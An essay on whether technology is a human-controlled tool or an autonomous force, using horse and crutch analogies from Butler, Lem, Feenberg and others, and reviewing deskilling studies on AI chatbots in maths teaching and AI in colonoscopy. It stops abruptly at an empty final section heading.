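# Is Technology a Tool Under Human Control or a Force of Its Own? The Horse and Crutch Analogies and the Governance of Advanced AI

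## What it means for technology to be a tool or a force of its own

A central dispute in the philosophy of technology is whether people direct the development of technology or whether that development carries them along. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem asked "Who causes whom?" in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a treatise on the future of science and civilization. He wrote that technology might lead humanity anywhere, even to ruin, or humanity might bend it to its own purposes. Joanna Zylinska, who translated the book, points out that the Polish word for technology is feminine. Lem's question therefore contains a "she" and sounds more like a question about two people than it does in English.

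The tool view, or instrumentalism, holds that a technology is a means to an end, and that the people who make and use it decide what it is for and how it develops. It is usually paired with the neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts carry no values of their own, so praise and blame belong only to people. The opposing view, known as autonomous technology, is that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of what anyone decides. Its defenders accept that engineers, buyers and ministers take part in this development, but think none of them has much say over what comes next.

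Both answers are older than Lem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a long period of confidence, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) well into the nineteenth century, in which people saw technology as the way to human flourishing. That confidence gave way to doubt with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country where owning a machine is a capital crime because its people fear that ever-better machines will replace them. Since then, people have often debated the question by comparing technology to, for example, a horse with a rider or a crutch that someone leans on.

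Lem stated the tool view, in which technology gives people means and they deserve the credit or blame for how they use them. He thought this would do as a brief introduction to the subject but not much more, because technology also changes, over time, the people who assign the credit and blame. He suggested that if doctors could bring the dead back to life, killing would still be wrong, but people would stop treating it as a crime.

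### What might run by itself

The claim that technology is "a force of its own" could refer to a single device, a large system on which people depend, or invention as a whole, and people easily shift between these meanings.

A thermostat runs by itself. Once a householder sets it to twenty degrees, it measures the room, compares the reading with the setting and turns the heating on or off accordingly, a loop that engineers call negative feedback. Devices differ widely in how much they do unattended. Lem borrowed a ranking from the French writer Pierre de Latil that starts with hammers and adding machines, passes through fire detectors (which react to their surroundings but have no feedback) and self-regulating engines, and reaches machines that can program themselves. A thermostat ranks low on this scale, while an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps of its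 own choosing with little instruction in between, ranks fairly high. A thermostat's ability to run by itself does not show that the history of central heating had to go the way it did.

A light bulb does nothing until someone presses a switch, but it depends on an electricity system made up of power stations, cables, control rooms, repair crews and millions of other customers. *Determining technology* (Swer, 2014) describes such systems as large structures that have people among their components, and observes that it is often far from clear who is guiding them. A customer controls almost every appliance at home, but can't steer the network and would have a hard time living without it.

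Radio, one of Lem's own examples, illustrates how invention as a whole develops. The first radio sets borrowed their form from the telephone. Later, when television threatened their business, manufacturers turned to pocket sets, stereo sound and high fidelity. Engineers designed each new product and customers paid for it, but nobody planned the sequence, and Lem likened it to a species that branches into new habitats when a competitor arrives. He also thought the process had a top speed. The United States had decided to spend twenty billion dollars on reaching the Moon around 1969, and he wrote that even two hundred billion would not have got it there in six months. Such a limit on pace would leave open whether anyone can choose the direction.

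Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A bicycle needs a rider to move, yet someone might still hold that it was bound to be invented and to take its present shape. A thermostat works unattended, but its owner can easily replace it. Every device could obey its owner perfectly even if nobody could prevent the next device from being developed. Swer suggests that some of the disagreement arises because instrumentalists tend to examine artifacts while their opponents tend to examine systems. An instrumentalist writing about hammers and an opponent writing about power grids may both be right.

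### What it means to control a technology

"Control" is just as ambiguous. A woman with a car can switch off the engine and choose whether to use the car for the school run or a bank robbery, but she can't choose whether cars exist, or whether the shops in her town moved out to the ring road because everyone else drives.

A person can also choose what a technology is used for but be unable to switch it off. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a novice enchants a broom to do his chores but doesn't know how to stop it, and chopping it in half leaves him with two enchanted brooms. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, connects the poem to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Wiener worried about designers, because people's instructions leave out much of what they mean and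 a machine acts on the instructions as given. By Elkus's account, Wiener thought that even a machine without anything like a human mind could beat its maker at a game if all the legal moves are knowable, there is a clear rule for scoring them, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher.

An off switch can also be useless when people depend too heavily on the technology to turn it off. An operator could shut down a city's electricity, but no operator will, because the hospitals and water pumps run on it. Elkus finds this kind of worry in the political scientist Langdon Winner, who thought that people adopt technologies to improve their lives and end up too dependent on them to have any real say.

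It also matters whose control is in question. Feenberg's *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003) discusses the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. One gun owner may rob a bank and another may enforce the law, and the slogan describes their choice well enough. But a legislature that makes guns legal or illegal is choosing between a society where guns are widespread and one without them. Feenberg calls this a "meta-choice", and no individual owner can make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly observes that the effects of a technology often show only in the aggregate, far from any one person's decision, and that companies, regulators and governments make most of the decisions. It concludes that the ethics of individual action is too narrow for the subject, which also needs a political philosophy.

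Society may still have less control than an individual does. Lem noted that a sensible person plans ahead and can change jobs, whereas no one planned civilization, at least until the end of the nineteenth century. Its circumstances determined what it did. He thought this might change, but only once food, clothing, transport and health had become as plentiful and as taken for granted as air.

### Feenberg's grid

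The philosopher Andrew Feenberg sorts the main theories of technology by asking two questions, one of which is whether people control invention as a whole. Technology is humanly controlled if we decide the next step in its development. It is autonomous if invention has its own laws and people merely follow them when they invent.

The other question is whether technology is neutral or value-laden, and he explains it by asking whether technology is more like money or more like religion. Money fits almost any way of life, since a monk and a gambler can both spend it. A religion commits its followers to one way of life and excludes others. If technology is like money, a society can adopt it and keep its own values. If it is like religion, adopting it means adopting a way of life, whether or not anyone meant to. (Feenberg adds that money is less innocent than it looks, as people who try to buy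 love discover.)

Two questions with two answers each give four positions.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism: Karl Marx | Instrumentalism: Samuel Florman |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism: Martin Heidegger | Critical theory: Andrew Feenberg |

Feenberg calls instrumentalism the standard modern view and ties it to the liberal faith in progress, but he doesn't name a proponent. The American engineer Samuel Florman is a reasonable example. In *Views of Technology*, a Gifford Lectures chapter, the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour reports Florman's view that technology is the product of human choice and responds to public demand in the market, and that more technology can usually deal with its bad side effects.

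Feenberg classes Marx as a determinist, someone who thinks technical advance drives history and serves basic human needs. On this mostly optimistic view, cars extend the feet, computers extend the brain, and people must adapt to technology. Marx did write that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia records a continuing dispute over whether he meant that the machines alone bring this about.

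Heidegger thought that modern technology turns everything, including people, into raw material, and that people do not control their own urge to control. Feenberg agrees that technologies carry values, but he denies that they all carry the same ones and thinks people can control them. He compares efficiency to a picture frame, which every painting in a museum has but which doesn't determine what the painting shows. In his view, different designs would support different ways of life, and citizens could help choose among them.

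Japan after 1868 illustrates two of the positions in the grid. Its new government adopted instrumentalism as state policy, importing Western technology to serve Japanese values under the slogan *wakon yosai*. Soon the technology seemed to be eroding the values it was meant to protect, as determinists would expect. How much of its distinctiveness Japan has kept is still disputed, and Feenberg thinks the choice between the two theories depends on the answer.

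The grid has drawbacks. Swer complains that once readers know which camp a philosopher belongs to, they tend to find in the books only what they expected. Winner, for example, is hard to place. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) takes up the claim that machines and systems can embody "specific forms of power and authority", which puts him in the lower row. Barbour's chapter presents him as a theorist of autonomous technology, which would place him beside Heidegger, yet he writes about particular machines and who gains by them, much as Feenberg does. Feenberg's own earlier scheme, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, grouped instrumentalism with substantivism because both treat technology as something people can accept or reject but not redesign.

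### Degrees, and changes over time

Few writers take an extreme position, and much of the field's vocabulary describes positions in between. Technological determinism combines two claims, that technical change follows a set course and that it shapes society. A person could accept either claim without the other, and authors often use the term for just one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses it for the idea that technology develops autonomously and irrevocably, while Swer uses it for the idea that technical development is a main driver of social change.

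Technological determinism also comes in degrees. The political scientist Bruce Bimber would reserve the term for the claim that past technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future for society. Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever believed this, so the definition excludes nearly everyone known as a determinist. A more useful distinction is between "hard" determinism, in which little besides technology matters, and "soft" determinism, in which technology is one strong influence among several. Barbour's chapter allows for something like the soft kind, in which technical systems have strong tendencies but enough people working against those tendencies could partly offset them.

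On the rival account, the social construction of technology, social groups rather than technical logic determine the form an invention takes. The standard example is the bicycle. The sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch showed that inventors in the late nineteenth century were building many kinds and disagreed about wheel size, seat position, air tyres and brakes. Racers wanted speed, while others wanted comfort or safety. Barbour thinks the model that won was neither logically nor technically necessary.

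Other terms describe how control over a technology changes as it ages. Technological momentum is the historian Thomas Hughes's idea that large technical systems are easy to shape when young and hard to shift once grown. The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's work of 1980, is that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are known. Lock-in occurs when a technology stays dominant because many people already use it, even if another would serve them better. For example, a family may find it hard to move to a new messaging app because everyone already uses the old one.

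Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for something less visible, the adjustment of ends to suit the available means. Elkus gives a small example from software, in which users learn to work around a fault in a program, then eventually forget it is a fault and assume the workaround is how the job is done.

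## Technology compared to a horse

Horses and crutches both recur in writing about technology. A horse is stronger than its rider and has a mind of its own, so writers use it to ask who is in charge. They use the crutch when they worry about people growing weak. In some horse comparisons the machine is the horse and a person holds the reins, while in others people are the horses and the machine is either their new owner or the tractor that puts them out of work.

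### The steam engine as a cheaper horse

*The Machines*, a part of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, reproduces a treatise that persuaded a country to get rid of its machines. The treatise answers an objector who says that machines may one day hear and speak, but that they will do so for our benefit, because people scrap any machine that stops being useful. To the objector, a steam engine is "only a more economical kind of horse" and will always rank below the people it works for.

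The horse analogy supports the view that technology is a tool under human control. People keep the machines that serve them and discard the others, as breeders do with horses, so machines can only improve in ways people want. The comparison came easily at the time because James Watt had rated his engines by the number of horses each could replace, which is where the unit of horsepower comes from. The treatise also describes both horse and engine as furnaces. A plough horse burns oats and beans, an engine burns coal, and both turn the heat into work.

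He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He imagines every machine vanishing at once, down to the last knife and lever, along with all knowledge of how to make more. He reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks, except for a few stragglers who would be worse off than monkeys within a year or two. Nobody decided to depend on machines to this degree. People took up each one because it was useful, and at the time they could have managed without it.

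He replies that people do scrap useless machines, but they also suffer for neglecting their machines. Anyone who keeps an outdated one, or makes too little effort to invent a better one, falls behind his rivals and may even die. He writes that machines "serve that they may rule". He concludes that the country can't destroy all its machines but should destroy as many as it can spare.

People's dependence on technology does not show that it controls them. A farmer who would starve without his horse still decides which field it ploughs, and people would die without rain, yet rain does not control them. The point about competition is harder to dismiss, but it shows control by other people. If a mill owner has to buy new looms because the mill across the valley has bought them, the pressure comes from the rival owner rather than the looms.

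The objector's comparison also has a flaw, which the treatise points out. Horses are about as strong as they were two generations ago, so their owners know what to expect, but engines keep improving. The treatise calls the speed of this improvement the most alarming feature of the case, since the human body took millions of years to reach its present form and never changed nearly so fast. It also notes that horses are stronger and faster than people but still live under human rule. People might likewise keep a few advantages over machines and still lose their dominance.

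Butler did not mean the argument seriously. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he complained that readers had taken the chapter as mockery of *On the Origin of Species*, when he had only wanted to show that a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition look defensible. The chapter is therefore poor evidence that Butler believed technology was autonomous, though his argument could be stronger than he thought.

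### People as the machines' horses

Butler had already reversed the comparison. In June 1863, when he was farming sheep in New Zealand, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He argued that people were making their own successors as rulers of the earth. Each year they gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for people. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

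Butler expected people to live comfortably under the machines. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs and cattle kindly, and that humanity would probably be better off in domestication than in its "present wild state". Machines could not eat people as people eat sheep, and they would need human hands to build, feed and mend them and to work their remains into new machines. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a great many people would die, and Butler thought machines would be at least as badly off without people.

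Near the end of the letter, he calls for a war to the death against machines of every sort. If readers find this impossible, he adds, their servitude has already begun. This is a very broad definition of servitude, since it would also make anyone who can't give up farming a slave to wheat.

The reversed comparison shows that comfort is poor evidence of control. A well-kept horse has a dry stable, regular meals and a vet, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. In Butler's *Erewhon*, the treatise's author makes this point when he complains that many people accept becoming the machines' horses because they expect to live well. He calls that future "dishonourable", though he does not argue that people would go hungry in it.

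The comparison is weak in casting machines as the owners. People keep horses for purposes such as hauling, racing or company, and choose and train them accordingly. The steam engines of 1863 had no purposes of their own. Butler cited self-regulation as evidence of their growing independence, but the governor on a steam engine worked like a thermostat, holding the engine at whatever speed an engineer had chosen. A machine that pursued goals through steps of its own choosing would make a more convincing owner, but Butler had no such example.

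*Erewhon* contains a way round this difficulty. A treatise in the book answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without people by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The clover spreads because the bee seeks nectar, though the clover itself has no purpose. Machines could spread through human effort in the same way and reshape people's lives without any purpose of their own. Horses did something similar when people filled their towns with stables, smithies and hay carts. But this argument doesn't support the idea that technology owns people, because nobody thinks that the clover owns the bee.

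### The ridden horse

A ridden horse takes orders, but it also sees where it is going and places its own feet. Aircraft engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center drew on this combination when they proposed that people should be able to operate an automated car or aircraft much as they ride a horse (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*).

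Flemisch and colleagues were reacting to the airliner cockpits of the late twentieth century. Manufacturers had added automation one device at a time, and for much of a flight pilots no longer steered but entered settings and watched displays. Pilots often asked "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who has only been watching is poorly placed to notice a fault or take over. Flemisch and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", the idea that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

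To explain the alternative, they describe a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to cross a crowded, unfamiliar park. He keeps stopping because he can't read his map and steer at the same time. Then he sees a policeman on horseback moving quickly through the same crowd while looking around and talking to people. The horse avoids trees and pedestrians without instructions. Its rider can feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins even while he attends to something else. If the horse is unsure of the way, it slows down, and the rider notices.

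Riders can give a horse more or less freedom. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein the horse chooses its own path, which leaves a cowboy free to rope cattle. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be ends of a continuum. Even on the loosest rein the rider stays in contact with the horse, can make small corrections, and can shorten the reins at any time.

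The proposed vehicle would have a control stick that pushes back against the operator's hand, so that the driver or pilot could feel where the vehicle was heading and take closer control by gripping more firmly. When its sensors gave an unclear picture, the vehicle would slow down or move more cautiously, and if the driver passed out it would bring itself to a safe state. Flemisch and colleagues compare how vehicles handle a disagreement with the person in charge. An ordinary car cannot disagree with its driver. In an automated airliner, either the pilot or the automation controls a given movement, and the automation's intentions are hard to make out. A horse and rider both act at once, and each can feel what the other is trying to do. A follow-up paper, Flemisch et al. (2008), compares rider and horse with driver and automation, as pairs that must resolve conflicting intentions.

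Both sides of the older debate assume that a thing either obeys or goes its own way. The ridden horse weakens that assumption, because control comes in degrees and can pass back and forth between rider and horse within seconds. The horse's independence is also part of its usefulness, since a mounted policeman can watch the crowd while his horse avoids obstacles on its own.

The same paper also gives reasons for caution. A young horse usually won't accept a rider until someone has broken it, and both horse and rider then need long training. Horses live in hierarchies and assign their riders a place in them. A nervous or inexperienced rider may rank below the horse, which matters most in dangerous situations, when one may have to follow the other. A horse whose rider gives inconsistent signals grows stiff and may stop responding to them. Flemisch and colleagues also recall Bellerophon, the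 hero of Greek myth whose winged horse threw him when he tried to fly too high. They say they don't want a temperamental vehicle, or one that routinely travels without an operator.

"The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction" (2003) proposed a design idea but included no experiment showing that drivers would do better with it. A horse avoids a tree because it doesn't want to hit it, so the rider benefits from the horse's concern for its own safety. That concern doesn't extend to branches high enough to hit only the rider. A vehicle has no such concern, so engineers have to supply all of it, including protection from hazards that threaten only the people on board. The comparison also covers only one rider and one horse. A medieval knight could be an excellent horseman and still have no choice about living in a society where a man of his rank had to own warhorses.

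### The horse that lost its job

In 1983, the economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief argued that people would become less important as a factor of production, just as horses did on farms when tractors first reduced their role and then ended it. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of about 26 million shortly before 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

Horse numbers declined late. They kept rising through the age of the railway, because trains took over the long journeys but people still needed horses to cart goods to and from the station. Early tractors also replaced horses for only some jobs, and farmers kept horses for hauling and other work. Then manufacturers fitted tractors with better air and oil filters, a hydraulic hitch for attaching implements, and rubber tyres, which made them good at hauling and let a farmer drive between distant fields. As tractors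 took over these jobs, fewer farmers found a horse's work worth the cost of its feed. Horse Nation's *The Horse's Job In a High-Tech World* summarises a 2017 essay on this history by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who called it "the collapse of the horse industry". The history is a warning to anyone who feels safe because machines can do only some of their work.

Whether human labour would lose its value as horse labour did depends on how fast machines that replace workers improve compared with tools that make workers more productive. A simple growth model gives a rough figure. If machines can fully replace workers, and buildings and other ordinary capital earn a third of all income, wages fall unless the tools improve at least a third as fast as the machines. If the machines improved by 10 per cent a year, for example, the tools would have to improve by about 3.3 per cent. Horses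 were in a much worse position because tractors kept improving while people did little to make horses more productive.

The main objection to Leontief's comparison is that people, unlike horses, can vote and own property. A worker who owned shares in a tractor company could have lost a job to a tractor and lived on the dividends, and voters can tax the owners of machines to support people who have no shares. Workers can also strike, sue, lobby and run for office to influence whether employers adopt machines.

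How far this objection helps depends on how widely people own property and how much their votes count. Many people own very little besides their ability to work. A strike is also a weaker threat when the employer no longer needs the strikers, so workers could lose some of their political power along with their jobs. The objection defeats the claim that people must end up like horses, but only if they use these powers while they have them.

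The replacement of horses by tractors is ambiguous evidence about who controls technology. Farmers chose the tractor and would have described it as a better tool, but to the horses, which had no say, it was an outside force. Leontief's comparison frightens people because it puts them in the horses' position, though some people would still choose the technology, as the farmers did.

### Wheat, horses and things that people breed

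A newer comparison again treats technology as the horse, but focuses on how people shaped the animal. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a technological artefact as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs. By this definition, irrigation canals and dogs are technologies, but rivers and wolves are not.

Ruby distinguishes technologies that are built from those that are bred. A car's makers start from metal and plastic, every part is there for a reason, and the engineer who designed it could explain each one given enough time. Farmers bred wheat and horses over thousands of years by keeping the seed of the plants they liked and mating the animals they liked, without knowing what a gene was. Ruby argues that AI belongs with the bred technologies, even though it reaches people as an app and looks like any other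 machine.

The companies that make AI describe it in similar terms. Arbesman, in *'Naches' for our Machines* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that AI is "grown more than designed", the result of repeating a simple improvement step an enormous number of times. He also quotes Anthropic's researchers, who compare the company's language models to living organisms because a simple training procedure written by people has produced mechanisms that are hard to understand.

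Breeding gives people real but imprecise power over something they don't understand. Breeders choose an animal for what they can see and get whatever else comes with it. American Quarter Horse breeders prized the heavily muscled descendants of a stallion called Impressive, and by breeding them spread a genetic disorder that causes attacks of trembling and paralysis. A developer who rewards an AI system for good answers similarly selects for what they can see.

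Most of the differences between horses and AI make the horse look safer. A mare carries a foal for eleven months, so breeds change slowly, and people have had thousands of years to learn what horses do. Developers can train a new AI model within months and run thousands of copies. But an AI company can stop a model, alter it and test it again in ways no breeder can with a horse.

Some people dislike this way of talking altogether. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (The Contrarian, 2026), by a writer from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk and think about public issues, argues that ChatGPT and Claude are products that people design, produce and operate, so lawmakers can regulate them. It also argues that talk of an unstoppable force makes voters give up before the debate has begun. The warning about defeatism is fair, but calling AI a bred technology doesn't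 commit anyone to calling it unstoppable. Governments license dogs, ban some breeds and set standards for seed, and officials can do this without being able to explain how the organisms work.

Whether domestication counts as control depends on what the owner wants to do. An owner can put a horse to work, sell it, keep it from breeding or have it killed. Owners as a group also decided how many horses there would be, and when tractors came they let the number fall by almost 90% in about forty years. This decline is better evidence of control than any rider's skill, because it shows that people could give horses up.

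People could give up working horses once tractors could replace them, but they could not do the same with wheat. Farmers control the plant's height, grain size and sowing date, probably more completely than any rider controls a horse. Yet billions of people eat wheat, and no substitute is ready to replace it. So the fact that people bred a technology doesn't settle whether they could stop using it, which depends on what else is available.

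Breeding does make a difference if a technology gets loose. Butler noted in his 1863 letter that machines depended entirely on people to reproduce. An abandoned car will rust, while a mare may have a foal. The wild horses of the American West descend from domestic animals, many of them Spanish, that escaped or were released, and the federal government still spends money every year rounding them up.

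## Technology compared to a crutch

A crutch has no motion or aims of its own and goes where its user puts it, so it seems more clearly a tool than a horse does. But people who call a technology a crutch are usually complaining that its users have come to need it. They think that people who need a thing no longer choose whether to use it.

### Tools as extra limbs

Butler's *Erewhon* contains a defence of machines as well as an attack on them. In *The Book of the Machines*, a rival author replies that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and that man is a "machinate mammal". On this account, other animals' limbs are all part of their bodies, while some of people's are detached and can be hundreds of miles away. A spade lengthens the digger's forearm, with the shaft as an additional bone and the iron plate as a new kind of hand. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a train is a foot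 that five hundred people can own at once.

On this account, people no more need to ask whether they or their machines are in charge than whether they control their own arms. But the rival author has one serious fear, that machines will make the weak as capable as the strong, so that weakness passes down the generations until the human body is "rudimentary", the biologists' word for an organ that has shrunk through disuse. His ideas about heredity are crude, but he has noticed that people with a good enough extra limb might lose the original.

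Five years after *Erewhon*, the German philosopher Ernst Kapp turned a similar idea into a theory. In *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877), he argued that people unconsciously model their tools on their own bodies, a process he called organ projection. The hammer copies the forearm and fist, the hook copies a bent finger, and the bowl copies a cupped hand. Kapp also compared railways with blood vessels and the telegraph with nerves. The theory fits the hammer better than the wheel, which resembles no part of the body. It also supports the tool view less than it seems to, because if the copying is unconscious, nobody chose the form that tools took.

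Sigmund Freud was more ambivalent. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) he wrote that man had become "a kind of prosthetic God", magnificent when wearing all his artificial organs, though they had not grown on to him and still gave him trouble. Freud himself wore an artificial palate after surgery for cancer in 1923, and it hurt him and made it hard to talk. He also noticed that one artificial organ can create the need for another. Without the railway, he wrote, his child would never have left town, and he would not have needed a telephone to hear the child's voice.

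### What a crutch does to a leg

Whether it is bad to need a crutch depends on the condition of the leg. A woman who has lost a leg can't get far without crutches, but her dependence comes from the injury, and the crutches let her go further than she otherwise could. Glasses and hearing aids work in the same way. A woman with a broken ankle needs crutches for only a couple of months, to keep her weight off the bone while it heals.

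If someone with two healthy legs went everywhere on crutches for a year, her leg muscles would weaken from lack of use, and she might come to need the crutches she had started using for convenience. Critics who call a technology a crutch nearly always have this kind of dependence in mind.

To find out which of these women a technology's users resemble, it helps to compare how the users do without it with how similar people who never had it do. If the users do worse, they have lost something by using it. Seeing them struggle without it isn't enough, because all three women would struggle on the day someone took their crutches away.

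Butler has the treatise against machines make this comparison for steam. The treatise argues that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not put people back where they were before it, because steam has allowed the population to grow. It would be as if the number of people had doubled overnight with no more food. The people in this example depend on steam without having become weaker. People can become unable to give up a tool because they have lost an ability, or because they have built things that only the tool can keep going. Lock-in is mostly about what people have built, while the crutch comparison is mainly about the lost ability.

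*Cognitive Crutches*, a short post on a mathematics teaching website, proposes that every learning tool should eventually make itself unnecessary. This is sensible for a pupil learning fractions, who is meant to end up able to do them, but it is too strict for tools in general. People don't think less of glasses because they need them every day. It also matters whether the ability is worth keeping. Almost everyone wants to be able to walk, but many people have stopped doing long division and don't miss it.

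The same technology can also be a different sort of crutch depending on its design. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, repeats his example of the spell checker. Early versions underlined a doubtful word and left the writer to correct it, which taught a little spelling. Autocorrect changes the word without comment, so the writer learns nothing. The two reviewers say their own spelling has got worse when they write by hand, though their impressions are weak evidence.

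### Plato's complaint about writing

The worry that a technology will weaken an ability people already have, as a crutch can weaken sound legs, is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. In a story Socrates tells, the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as a remedy for poor memory. Thamus replies that an inventor is not the best judge of his own invention. He predicts that people who learn to write will become forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising their memories. They will also read a great deal without being taught, and will think they know things that they don't.

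Thamus's complaint that writing would weaken memory survives only because Plato wrote it down. Thamus was probably right, since few people today could recite an epic poem as Greek singers did. But the loss has been worth it, because a person with a library can find out far more than anyone could memorise, and libraries rarely disappear without warning.

The dependence argument therefore has to establish more than the loss of an ability. First, a tool does a job so well that its users stop practising it. Their ability then fades, or never develops. Finally, the tool is missing, wrong, or controlled by someone whose interests differ from theirs, and they need the ability they lack. The case against writing fails at this last step.

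The case against autopilots is stronger, because an autopilot is designed to hand back control when something goes wrong. In February 2009, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, began to lose lift and its autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and fifty people died. The New Atlantis reports Carr's view that pilots lose their ability to fly after years of watching instruments. But American investigators blamed the crew for failing to monitor the flight, and a single crash can't show whether the captain had lost a skill, never had it, or panicked. The reviewers also accept that automation has tended to make flying safer. An airline could reasonably prefer automated flights with slightly rusty pilots to flights that skilled pilots fly entirely by hand.

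### Mathematics with a chatbot

A proper test needs a comparison group that never had the tool. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering around 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

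The school places students in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

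| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks only | 28 | 32 |
| With GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| With GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students who used GPT Base did 48% better in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17% worse on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that the practice was for. The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had harmed students by teaching them mistakes. They sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only about half the time. On problems where it tended to be wrong, the students who used it got much lower practice marks, but its errors had far less effect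 on their marks for the matching exam problems. Students with GPT Base did not believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. Thamus predicted roughly the same about readers.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that students failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one. They resemble a child who is carried everywhere and learns to walk late. Four sessions at one school cannot show whether the students would have caught up or fallen further behind over several years. The practice also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to get answers the quickest way. Chatbots have become much better at mathematics since 2023, so they would now give fewer wrong answers, but students would also have less reason to check them.

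The difference in how much students learned with the two chatbots is a problem for the neutrality thesis. Both chatbots ran on the same model, and the students had the same problems and the same exam. The chatbots differed in a set of instructions that the students never saw. The design therefore affected how much the students learned, as Feenberg would expect, and the researchers and teachers controlled the design. The students could type whatever they liked but could not choose which chatbot they used.

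### Doctors who had used AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and afterwards used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

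The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

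On days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

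The study has no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead, and the number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Zhou points out that nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when a rate starts out unusually high. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive on days without it rather than less skilled.

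*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors as a group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was taken away. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the experienced ones did not.

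Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Their trial also has weaknesses. It counted polyps by estimated size without waiting for laboratory results, and several of the newer doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Those doctors also had up to two years to improve with ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill. The AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

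*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The fear that AI will weaken doctors' skills is plausible, but so far it rests on that study, which had no control group, and the Norwegian trial did not find the same loss.

### The Stanford review

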